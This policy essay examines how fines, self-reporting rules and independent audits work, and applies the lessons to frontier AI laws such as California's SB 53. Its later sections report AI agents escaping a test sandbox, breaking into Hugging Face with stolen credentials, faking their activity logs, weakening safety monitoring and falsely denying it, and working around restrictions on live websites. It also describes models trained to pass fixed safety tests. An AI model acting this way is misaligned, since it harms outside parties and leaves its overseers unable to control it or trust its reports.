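American regulators tested cars on rollers in a laboratory, following a published pattern of speeds. Software in some cars detected these tests from signs such as the steering wheel's position, the car's speed and how long the engine had been running. It ran the pollution controls fully during a test and weakened them on the road, where some of these cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, which damage people's lungs.

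Regulators' ordinary tests did not reveal this. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, paid researchers at West Virginia University to test three diesel cars on the road with portable equipment. In 2014 the researchers reported that two of the cars, both Volkswagens, had emissions far above the limit.

Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update. California's air regulator tested the updated cars and found that they still polluted too much. The company admitted the cheating in September 2015, after regulators threatened not to approve its 2016 diesels for sale.

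About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Volkswagen pleaded guilty to American criminal charges in 2017 and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties, on top of a settlement of up to $14.7 billion, mostly to buy back or fix cars and compensate owners. Its total costs eventually exceeded €30 billion.

Volkswagen had faced a maximum fine of $37,500 per car all along, or about $18 billion for the first 482,000 American cars that regulators identified. This didn't stop the company, presumably because the people involved thought that nobody would catch them. Testing a few cars on ordinary roads would probably have deterred them more than raising the maximum fine.

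AI developers could make the same kind of mistake without intending to deceive anyone. If a regulator always used the same 500 questions to test whether a model helps with biological weapons, a developer could train its model to refuse those questions and others like them. The model might pass and still help someone who asked differently. A regulator would need to change its questions often and test the version of the model that customers use.

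### Europe's data protection fines

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018. It allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide annual revenue for the most serious violations, a higher maximum than the AI Act sets for general-purpose models. Regulators announced fines totaling about €1.2 billion in 2025, according to DLA Piper's *GDPR Fines and Data Breach Survey* (2026).

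Imposing a fine does not guarantee that the regulator will collect it. Ireland oversees many of the largest American technology companies because they have their European headquarters there. The table uses figures from The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission owed more than €4 billion in fines* (2026).

| Year of decision | Fines imposed by Ireland | Amount collected by January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
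| 2021 | €225 million | €800,000 |
| 2022 | just over €1 billion | €17 million |
| 2023 | €1.55 billion | €815,000 |
| 2024 | €652 million | €582,500 |

Since 2020, Ireland's Data Protection Commission has imposed about €4.04 billion in fines and collected about €20 million, or 0.5%. It can't collect a fine until a court confirms it, and most of the unpaid fines are under appeal. Some may never be paid. In March 2026, a Luxembourg court set aside a €746 million fine that the country's own regulator had imposed on Amazon in 2021 and sent the case back to that regulator, according to the law firm CMS.

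Delay makes a fine much cheaper. If a company earns 10% a year on its money and owes no interest, a €100 million fine paid five years late costs it as much as paying about €62 million on time. It may also keep the profits from the violation in the meantime.

The evidence on conduct is mixed. *Does Privacy Regulation Harm Content Providers*, a 2022 study of news and media websites, found that sites tracked visitors less when the GDPR began, but tracking on EU sites rebounded within months. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking* (2024) found that tracking grew everywhere, but less among publishers subject to the law. So the GDPR probably made some difference even though tracking didn't fall. According to *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026), the structure of the tracking industry has largely stayed the same.

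Where regulators enforce the law seems to affect how firms behave. Help Net Security's *GDPR works, but only where someone enforces it* describes research in which many websites applied their privacy measures only to visitors from the EU, where the law required them, even though the sites had the technology to protect everyone.

This evidence doesn't isolate the effect of the large fines. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (2024) examined the period around France's €50 million fine against Google in 2019, but it measured website use, not companies' compliance, and couldn't show that the fine caused the changes. Still, if a high maximum fine were enough by itself to make companies comply, the early drop in tracking should have lasted. AI companies could similarly use appeals to delay payment.

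### Whether the results carry over to frontier AI

The studies that found enforcement worked involved violations that officials could measure, such as a paper mill exceeding its monthly limit. Fines should work best on AI duties that are similarly clear, such as publishing a report before release, running a promised test or reporting an incident within 72 hours. It is much harder to measure whether a developer's precautions are good enough, and a regulator that fined only the clear violations could encourage developers to meet the formal requirements without becoming safer.

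The studies also covered many firms over many years, whereas frontier AI has only a handful of developers. Having so few could help a regulator at first, because all of them would hear about a fine the same day. But among the paper mills, more than half of the effect had gone by the second year, and a regulator that rarely found violations would have few chances to remind developers that it was serious about enforcement.

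Gray and Shadbegian (2005), in *When and Why Do Plants Comply?*, found that in the 1980s, paper mills owned by larger firms responded less to inspections and more to other enforcement actions. Frontier AI developers are mostly large companies or closely tied to them, so the finding gives some reason not to rely on inspections without penalties, though evidence about paper mills can't settle much about AI.

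The biggest difference is that the worst AI harms would be rare. Suppose ten developers each had a 1% chance every year of causing a catastrophe, so the world could expect one every ten years. If penalties cut the risk by two-thirds, the world could expect one every 30 years, and it might take most of a century to be confident that the penalties had worked.

A regulator would therefore have to measure something that happens more often. For example, it could hire security experts to try to steal each developer's model weights every few months, without warning the staff who guard them. If the experts succeeded less often after one developer paid a fine, both there and at other developers, the regulator would have evidence much like that from the paper mills.

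## Which design gets firms to report their own failures?

Firms report their own failures when they expect to be worse off if they stay silent. A law can reduce the penalties for firms that report or increase the risks for those that don't, and the evidence from aviation and pollution favors doing both. Outside auditors can uncover some of the failures that firms don't report. But in the best experiment on the subject, auditors often lied for the firms that hired them. They lied far less once somebody else chose them, paid them and checked their work.

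### A discount for confessing

Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell set out the basic argument in a 1994 paper. Suppose a regulator catches one violation in ten and fines the firm $10 million, so a firm that stays silent pays an average of $1 million per violation. If the regulator offers to settle for slightly less than $1 million with any firm that reports itself, firms should accept. A violation still costs them about $1 million, so they have almost as much reason to obey the law as before.

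The regulator saves money because it doesn't have to investigate firms that report themselves. If 300 of 1,000 firms break a rule and the regulator investigates a tenth of all firms at random, it needs 100 investigations. If all 300 report themselves, it needs only 70, a tenth of the remaining 700. It can't stop investigating, because firms will accept the offer only if they risk the $10 million fine by staying silent.

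Robert Innes found further benefits, which Stafford (2005) summarizes in *Does Self-Policing Help the Environment?* Firms that report a violation repair the damage, while silent firms repair it only if they are caught. Firms that plan to report also have less reason to spend money on hiding violations. But the offer works best on firms that expect to get caught. If reporting costs $1 million and getting caught costs $10 million, a firm with a 20% chance of detection saves money by reporting, because silence would cost it $2 million on average. A firm with a 5% chance saves money by staying silent, which would cost it only $500,000 on average.

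A firm that reports its own violation should still owe something, but less than it would expect to owe if it stayed silent. If it owed nothing, it could break the rule and report itself without penalty, so the fine would deter nobody. But if reporting exposes a firm to lawsuits, even a complete waiver of the fine may be too small a reward. If California waived its $1 million fine for developers that reported their own violations, and the attorney general would otherwise catch one violation in ten, the waiver would save a developer about $100,000 on average. If the report also raised the chance of a $50 million court judgment by one percentage point, it would add $500,000 to the developer's expected costs, and its lawyers would advise against reporting.

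### How a higher fine can produce more lies

*Truth or Consequences?* (Livernois and McKenna, 1996) models firms that have to report whether they are complying and a regulator that can force known violators to clean up. Under plausible conditions, lower fines for violations produce more compliance in this model, and the cheapest policy is to set the fine at zero.

A hypothetical paper mill shows how this can happen. Keeping its discharge clean costs $200,000 a year. If it admits to a violation, it pays the fine, and the regulator makes it clean up for the second half of the year, which costs $100,000. If it lies, it has a 20% chance of getting caught, in which case it pays $500,000 for lying on top of the fine and the cleanup.

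| Fine for the violation | Cost of complying | Cost of admitting a violation | Expected cost of lying | What the mill does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $200,000 | $100,000 | $120,000 | Admits it and cleans up for half the year |
| $100,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 | $140,000 | Lies, and probably never cleans up |
| $500,000 | $200,000 | $600,000 | $220,000 | Complies all year |

The middle fine is the worst of the three, because it is high enough to discourage honesty but too low to make the mill comply. A very high fine works here, so the example isn't a general argument against fines, but it does show that legislators shouldn't raise the fine for a failure without considering the penalty for hiding it. If both penalties were $1 million, a developer that had already failed would have much less reason to admit it.

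### How a duty to disclose can discourage testing

A firm can also avoid learning bad news by not looking for it. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) compares a rule that makes firms publish whatever they learn about their products' dangers with a rule that lets them stay silent.

Suppose a company has a duty to disclose the results of any safety test it runs. It is considering a $2 million test that is equally likely to produce good or bad results. It would earn $16 million after good results and $6 million after bad ones, an average of $11 million. If it doesn't test, customers will assume the product is about as risky as most, and the company will earn $10 million. The test would raise its average earnings by only $1 million, which is less than the test costs, so the company won't run it.

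Without the duty, the company could hide a bad result. Customers would be a little suspicious of its silence, but they couldn't tell whether it was hiding a bad result or had never run the test. If a silent company earns $9 million, testing brings in an average of $12.5 million, so the test is worth $3.5 million. The company runs it and publishes the result only if it is good.

Either rule can be better for society, depending on how many tests the duty discourages. In the model, the choice doesn't matter under strict liability, because customers know they will get compensation for any injury and so don't care about the test results. Under negligence, it matters as much as with no liability, because firms take enough care to avoid having to pay.

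A duty to disclose might discourage testing less in AI than in Polinsky and Shavell's model, which is about dangers to customers. Most victims of an AI-designed virus would not be the developer's customers, so a bad test result might not hurt sales much, though it could still bring lawsuits or delay a release. Polinsky and Shavell also note that a duty to disclose would clearly be desirable if the government could perfectly control how much firms test. California's SB 53 lets developers decide which tests to run, so they can avoid tests that might produce bad results.

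### What aviation did

On December 1, 1974, a TWA jet descended too early on its way to an airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had made almost the same mistake in the same place and survived. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed to pass the warning to other airlines.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976 in response to that crash. It has pilots, air traffic controllers and others report to NASA because they were reluctant to confess to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can suspend their licenses. NASA removes the names before it shares a report. The FAA can't use the reports to punish people, except for reports about accidents or crimes, which NASA passes on with the names.

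If the FAA learns about a mistake in some other way, such as from a controller, it can still record a violation. But it waives the fine or suspension if the pilot can prove that they sent NASA a report within 10 days. The waiver covers only inadvertent violations by pilots who have had no other violation in the previous five years. It excludes accidents, crimes and cases that show a pilot to be unqualified.

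A pilot who has just broken a rule and wonders whether anybody noticed therefore has a good reason to file a report that week. NASA has received more than two million reports, but it warns against using them to calculate how common a problem is, because nobody knows how many events go unreported.

Danish air traffic controllers rarely reported their mistakes because they could be punished and journalists could obtain the reports. In 2001 the Danish parliament made reporting mandatory for pilots, controllers and some other aviation workers, and allowed fines for those who failed to report. It also made the reports confidential and protected people from punishment over what they reported within 72 hours, the same deadline that New York and Illinois later set for AI developers. The protection didn't cover accidents, sabotage or substance abuse.

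Reports to Danish air traffic control rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year of the new system.

Nearly all of the increase must have come from people reporting events they would previously have kept quiet about, because Danish airspace can't have become 60 times more dangerous in a year. The increase doesn't show whether the protection, the confidentiality or the threat of a fine persuaded them, because all three began together. It also doesn't show that flying became safer, or that people reported their worst mistakes as readily as their small ones.

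Later changes are even harder to interpret. If the number of reports had fallen from 900 to 600, controllers might have been making fewer mistakes, or they might have stopped trusting the reporting system. Finding out which would require a record that the controllers didn't write, such as radar data showing how often aircraft came too close to each other. An AI regulator could similarly compare a developer's incident reports with a random sample of its internal logs.

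The NASA and Danish systems protect individuals, and a pilot, unlike a company's shareholders, has a personal interest in preventing crashes. These systems are therefore better evidence for protecting employees of AI companies than for protecting the companies themselves.

The FAA has a separate program that lets airlines avoid a fine if they promptly disclose their own violations and stop them. In March 2007 the program got Southwest Airlines to disclose that it had flown 46 jets without required inspections for fuselage cracks, but nobody made sure that the airline stopped flying them. It flew them on more than 1,400 flights over the next several days, with the knowledge of an FAA supervisor who was supposed to be overseeing the airline. Two FAA inspectors eventually took the matter to Congress. The FAA proposed a $10.2 million fine in 2008, and Southwest later settled for $7.5 million.

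### Who reports their own pollution

Since 1995, the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has offered companies something close to Kaplow and Shavell's bargain. Under its Audit Policy, a company can avoid most or all of a fine if it finds a violation through an internal audit, discloses it, and corrects it within 60 days. It still has to pay back any money it saved by breaking the rule. A company that finds the violation in some other way can get a 75% reduction. The policy excludes repeated violations, crimes, and violations that could cause serious harm.

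Stafford points out that a discount like this can't by itself persuade more companies to obey the law, because it only makes violations cheaper. It can get existing violations fixed sooner and free inspectors to concentrate on companies that don't report. In Stafford's records of about 9,500 hazardous waste facilities from 1992 to 2001, inspections were less likely in states with their own self-disclosure policies. That may have been an efficient use of inspectors, but cutting inspections everywhere would also weaken the threat that makes companies report.

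By 2001, half the states had some policy of this kind. Some made a company's audits privileged, so regulators or opponents in court couldn't obtain them. Others granted immunity from penalties for violations that an audit uncovered. The EPA consistently refused to treat audits as privileged.

The evidence on these state laws conflicts. A National Conference of State Legislatures survey of facilities found that the laws had no effect on how much companies audited themselves or disclosed, according to Stoner and Miller's *National Conference of State Legislatures Study Finds That State Environmental Audit Laws* (1999). Stoner and Miller both worked for the EPA, so they weren't neutral, although the survey wasn't theirs. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found otherwise in *Coerced Confessions* (2008), which examined who used the federal Audit Policy. Facilities were more likely to disclose violations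 if their state gave them immunity for doing so, and also if regulators had recently inspected them or taken other enforcement action against them.

Short and Toffel's second finding fits the theory well, since a company that has just seen an inspector will think silence is riskier. But *Corporate Self Policing and the Environment* (2006) found no evidence for it. That study compared 551 companies that had used the policy with 551 that hadn't but that regulators had caught breaking the law. This comparison may hide the effect of inspections, because regulators must already have been paying attention to the second group to catch it. Short and Toffel's finding therefore seems more convincing, though not certain.

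*Big field, small potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) compared violations that companies reported themselves with those that the EPA found. The self-reported violations were mostly minor, such as failing to file a required form, and were less likely to involve actual pollution. Perhaps these companies had no worse violations to report, but the pattern also fits companies confessing to small violations and hiding large ones. An AI developer with the same choice might readily admit to filing a transparency report late but keep quiet about a model that had evaded its controls.

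In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2011) found that companies that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves improved their compliance and drew less scrutiny from regulators. In a 2008 draft, they found strong evidence of both effects only among facilities that already had clean records. Among facilities with a history of violations, they found no sign that the commitment predicted better compliance. A regulator would therefore be making a mistake if it went easy on every AI developer that reported itself.

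The EPA has also had trouble checking who deserves the discount. In 2022 its inspector general found that the agency lacked adequate controls to ensure its screening of electronic self-reports worked, according to Kirkland's *EPA to Increase Review of Voluntary Self-Disclosures of Violations*.

### When people lose money for reporting an injury

Many employers reward workers for going a month or a year without a recorded injury. If each member of a crew of 20 gets $500 for an injury-free month, a worker who reports a sprained wrist costs the crew $10,000. Managers have similar reasons not to report injuries, because their bonuses may depend on the injury rate and customers may not hire a contractor whose rate is high.

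Several studies have found that many injuries go unreported in workplaces like these. In 1999, Glenn Pransky and colleagues reported on about 100 packing workers whose managers had set a goal of no reported injuries. Fewer than 5% had officially reported a work-related injury or illness in the past year, but 30% said that such a problem had made them miss work or had restricted what they could do. In a 2009 survey by the Government Accountability Office, more than a third of occupational health practitioners said they had been pressured to give workers insufficient treatment. Employers must usually record an injury that needs more than first aid, so treating a cut with a bandage instead of stitches can keep it out of their records.

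Punishing workers for injuries seems to discourage reporting more than reward programs do. Hester Lipscomb and colleagues surveyed more than 1,000 apprentice carpenters for a 2013 study. Reporting was about half as common at worksites that disciplined workers for getting hurt, while reward programs had little clear effect. Both results rely on the apprentices' accounts of their worksites, and worksites that punish injured workers probably discourage reporting in other ways too.

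Fines can also increase reporting if they punish firms for failing to record injuries rather than for the injuries themselves, as OSHA's record-keeping fines did in the late 1980s. An AI law should likewise impose its heaviest penalties for unreported incidents rather than for the number reported. Developers should also avoid paying safety staff bonuses for low incident counts.

Even an honest count of small injuries can mislead people about the risk of a disaster. The Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, killing 11 workers. Company officials were on board that day partly to celebrate the rig's seven years without an injury serious enough to make anyone miss a day of work.

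### Auditors who told the truth

A law can also require an outside audit instead of relying on a firm to report its own failures. But the firm usually hires the auditor, which creates a conflict of interest. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested what happens when the firm doesn't hire the auditor.

The experiment took place in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, highly polluting factories there had needed a yearly audit, with three visits to measure their air and water pollution. The state could withdraw an auditor's license for false reports, and no audit firm could work for the same factory for more than three years in a row. But each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The typical price was about 24,000 rupees, or $480, though a proper audit cost around 40,000 rupees for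 most of these factories. Many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements they reported.

The researchers worked with the state regulator and 473 factories. They randomly assigned about half to a new system, which changed several things at once:

- The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each factory.
- A central fund paid every auditor the same fee, 45,000 rupees, which was enough to cover the work.
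- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the repeat readings most closely earned up to 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

The other factories kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, engineers secretly repeated some of the auditors' readings at these factories too, so the researchers could see how much those auditors were lying.

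| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings of particles in the air that fell just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Engineers' readings that fell in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as legal | 29% | about 5% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles, but the engineers found that 59% did. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from hiring better auditors.

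Factories in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of factories in the old system, mostly because they discharged cleaner water. A few extremely dirty factories in the old system account for part of that gap, which shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers limited the influence of the most extreme readings.

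However, the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. Nearly all of the reduction under honest audits came from the dirtiest factories, probably because the regulator saved its harshest punishments for them. When a factory exceeded a limit more than tenfold, the regulator threatened to close it or cut off its electricity over 70% of the time, compared with less than 10% of the time for a factory just over the limit.

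The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. They also doubt that the parts would work well alone. Without repeat readings, an auditor could take the higher fee and keep inventing numbers. By their rough estimate, the reform cost $1,300 per factory and produced $7,300 in benefits. The experiment lasted only two years, and with more time the engineers might have started colluding with the auditors too.

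Illinois will let AI developers choose and pay their own auditors, as Gujarat's factories did. Its ban on fees that depend on the findings won't help much if an auditor expects to lose next year's contract over a harsh report. A state agency could instead assign the auditors and pay them from a fee on developers. A new auditor would need months to understand a frontier developer's systems, so the agency should probably keep each auditor with the same developer for several years, as Duflo and colleagues suggest for financial audits.

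Repeat checks would be harder for AI than for water. Two competent laboratories should get similar numbers from the same river, but one team of biologists may get dangerous instructions out of a model when another team fails, because it is better at prompting. A different result from a second team would therefore not prove that the first had lied. The checkers could instead use the developer's logs to confirm that the auditor ran the tests it described, on the right version of the model, and reported the results accurately.

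## How have frontier developers behaved under these laws so far?

Frontier developers have published safety frameworks under California's SB 53, but a watchdog group has twice accused OpenAI of not following its own. California doesn't appear to have fined anyone under the act. When OpenAI's agents broke into another company in July 2026, state officials said the act didn't require a report. The attorney general later sued under much older laws.

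### Promises before SB 53

In 2023, leading AI companies began making voluntary safety commitments to the White House. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on their publicly disclosed behavior. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 52%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A company with excellent security could score zero if it disclosed nothing about it, so these scores measure disclosure better than precautions.

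Companies could also fail to keep a promise without legal penalty. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, Google and other developers promised to be open about how they assessed their models' risks. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, calling the release experimental, but took about three weeks to publish a short safety document on it. SB 53 now requires developers to publish a report by the time they release a model, so a similar delay could lead to a fine.

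A company can also withdraw a promise before it has to keep it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind have all weakened or dropped promises to stop work on models that came close to certain danger levels, according to the latest AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter rules. KQED reported the finding in *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. It fits the worry that SB 53 rewards developers for promising less, but competition also gives them a reason to drop expensive promises.

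### The complaints about OpenAI's framework

Anthropic published its framework for SB 53 in December 2025, just before the act took effect. OpenAI already had its Preparedness Framework, and in May 2026 it added the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which focuses on the company's regulatory obligations.

Large developers also have to send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The act exempts them from public records requests, so outsiders can't judge their quality. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at a hearing in August 2026 that "it's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53",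 according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

The first public accusation came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards called for in its Preparedness Framework. These safeguards were meant to stop models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The framework called for them on models rated "high" for cybersecurity risk, and GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to which OpenAI had given that rating.

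OpenAI denied breaking the law, as Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. It said the safeguards were needed only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods. The company called its framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the safety report released with the model. Its tests had found no such autonomy, though the company admitted it had no definitive way to measure this ability.

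The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped public benchmarks for autonomous work. Nathan Calvin of Encode said the framework didn't look ambiguous to him.

The dispute is mostly about whether OpenAI explained its promise or changed it. Under SB 53, a developer can change its framework if it publishes and justifies the change. But the act would be nearly useless if a developer could reinterpret an inconvenient promise on the day it released a model. The Midas Project's complaint looks reasonable on the public evidence, although a court might hesitate to fine a company over wording that people can honestly read in two ways.

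The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. It has not announced a penalty over the release.

In September the Midas Project accused OpenAI of at least three more violations. OpenAI had said in its new framework that it would assign every model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories: cyberattacks, weapons such as biological ones, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It then released three models without publishing any tiers, as Forlini (2026) explains in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. The maximum fine would be $3 million if a court counted each model as one violation and $12 million if it counted each of the 12 missing ratings.

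OpenAI again said it was confident it had complied. It had evaluated the models under the Preparedness Framework instead, and had given GPT-6 Astra the highest rating for cybersecurity risk. But according to the Midas Project, that framework has no assessment for loss of control.

This complaint seems stronger than the one about GPT-5.3-Codex, because anyone can check whether the ratings appear in OpenAI's reports. OpenAI may have assigned them privately, but SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of such assessments with each new model. The missing category is also very important, because OpenAI had lost control of some of its agents two months earlier.

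### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks and confined them to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. The sandbox's only link to the outside was a service for downloading software packages.

According to OpenAI, the agents found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved from computer to computer inside the company until they reached one with internet access. They reasoned that Hugging Face might have the answers to their test, and broke in using stolen credentials and other methods. KQED reports that Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions.

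METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later investigated with OpenAI's permission. It found that about 1,200 agents had discovered an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Agents had also faked parts of their own activity logs.

Hugging Face detected the attack and stopped it without OpenAI's help. It announced the breach on July 16, and OpenAI said on July 21 that its models were responsible.

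### Whether OpenAI had to report it

Three of SB 53's four categories of critical safety incident require death, injury or catastrophic damage, and the break-in caused nothing of the kind. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, therefore focus on the fourth, which covers models that deceive their developer. It has three requirements:

- *The model used deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring.* In July, Arnold and Llerena couldn't tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR's later finding about the faked logs suggests that some of them had.
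- *This happened outside a test designed to produce that behavior.* KQED reads the act as excluding the kind of test that OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena disagree, since OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking on set tasks and hadn't planned for an attack on a real company. Their reading fits the act's wording better.
- *The deception showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe.* Arnold and Llerena think this is the hardest requirement to meet, because the attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage.

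State officials concluded that OpenAI had no duty to report. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told the August hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold". The legal question seems less clear-cut than he implied, mainly because of the faked logs, but no court has ruled on it.

If the duty applied, OpenAI had 15 days from discovering the incident to report it to the state. OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face, which would put its July 21 public statement within that deadline, though a blog post isn't a report to the state. However, OpenAI has acknowledged that it noticed irregular activity as early as May. A deadline that starts at discovery gives developers that monitor their agents badly more time to report, because they discover incidents later.

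Even a timely report might not have told California officials how hard the sandbox was to escape or whether OpenAI had ignored earlier warnings. Arnold and Llerena note that the state laws require little more than the date and a brief summary.

European law was stricter. According to Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, the break-in was reportable under the EU's AI Act, and OpenAI told the European AI Office about it. The European Commission did not gain the power to fine such companies until August 2, after OpenAI had publicly disclosed the break-in, so fear of an immediate fine probably didn't prompt the disclosure.

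SB 53's supporters wanted it to produce evidence about AI risks for later laws. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to manage their risks while giving government the means to verify their claims. The act did badly on its first big test, because officials learned about the year's most important incident from public announcements.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. That bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down. Newsom's office replied that SB 53 was designed to be updated. In September 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans that revived parts of the vetoed bill, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

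OpenAI now says it wants stricter rules too. It asked California to strengthen SB 53, and it asked Congress for mandatory testing, independent assessment and incident reporting, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. These requests show which rules the company says it would accept, but they aren't evidence that it has become more careful.

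### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation into the break-in and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued the company in San Francisco on November 16.

California Attorney General Bonta's central claim is that the attack was foreseeable. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew to be dangerous. It also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, the company missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's computers.

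Bonta also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public. The company had said that it monitored its models and tested them in secure sandboxes, but he alleges that it was breaking its own internal policies and continuing experiments despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak.

The complaint describes other incidents, including attacks on foreign government databases that held health information and one in which agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. Bonta says OpenAI recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents "over 80 times during testing".

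He also accuses the company of obstructing the investigation. It allegedly refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about and answered subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

No court has tested these allegations. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the state was singling out the company over a problem every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports since the attack, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for spotting agents that depart from its instructions or goals. He also said OpenAI had worked constructively with the attorney general's office, which contradicts Bonta's account.

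Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices, give up any profits from the risky ones, and pay civil penalties.

### Why California relied on general law

The caption of Bonta's complaint cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, but not SB 53. Unfair competition law covers unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices in any industry. Public nuisance law lets officials stop conduct that endangers the community. Local governments in California used it to get $305 million from three former makers of lead paint.

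The most obvious reason for Bonta to avoid SB 53 is that another part of the state government had already said the attack didn't trigger the law's reporting duty. He could still have accused OpenAI of breaking its published framework, which SB 53 also penalizes. But he alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies, which may include commitments that the published framework doesn't.

The older laws also offer stronger remedies. SB 53's penalty section provides only for fines, so a judge might have no power under it to make OpenAI rebuild its test environment. A judge can order changes like that under the unfair competition law. That law also doesn't require the state to show that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone, whereas SB 53 excuses some false statements made reasonably and in good faith.

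The unfair competition law's maximum penalty is $2,500 per violation, so 80 violations could cost OpenAI up to $200,000. But courts can count each misleading communication separately, and California won about $302 million from Johnson & Johnson over deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants. If a judge found that OpenAI had misled people 100,000 times, the maximum would be $250 million, far more than SB 53 is likely to produce.

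The state may still use SB 53 indirectly, because breaking another law can count as an unlawful business practice, so the state's choice of caption doesn't prove that SB 53 is useless.

General law doesn't tell developers in advance what they have to do, which is a serious drawback. No statute on unfair competition specifies how secure a sandbox has to be or how often a developer must check its logs. A judge might eventually decide, but other developers could spend years guessing. The state also had more influence over OpenAI than it would over most companies. In October 2025, Bonta's office agreed not to oppose OpenAI's corporate restructuring after the company promised, among other things, to prioritize safety, according to MLex's *California AG won't oppose OpenAI's recapitalization* (2025).

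Other states have taken a similar approach to chatbots. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI under consumer protection and nuisance law and wants to hold its chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. By the time California sued, at least eight states had accused OpenAI of harming children or deceiving adults with ChatGPT.

### What companies disclosed without being fined

By October 16, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehavior by its agents, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Later that month it described two more, in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. ABC News reported that one of the agents then falsely denied having done so.

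Bonta's figure of more than 80 is much higher than 19, which suggests that a subpoena can uncover what voluntary disclosure doesn't. The two counts may use different definitions, though, and one published case could include many losses of control.

In October 2026, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which reported that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them belonging to U.S. government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

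The companies were often slow to tell the people affected. An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, but the government didn't hear about it until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). In July one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The police had marked the tip as spam but called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

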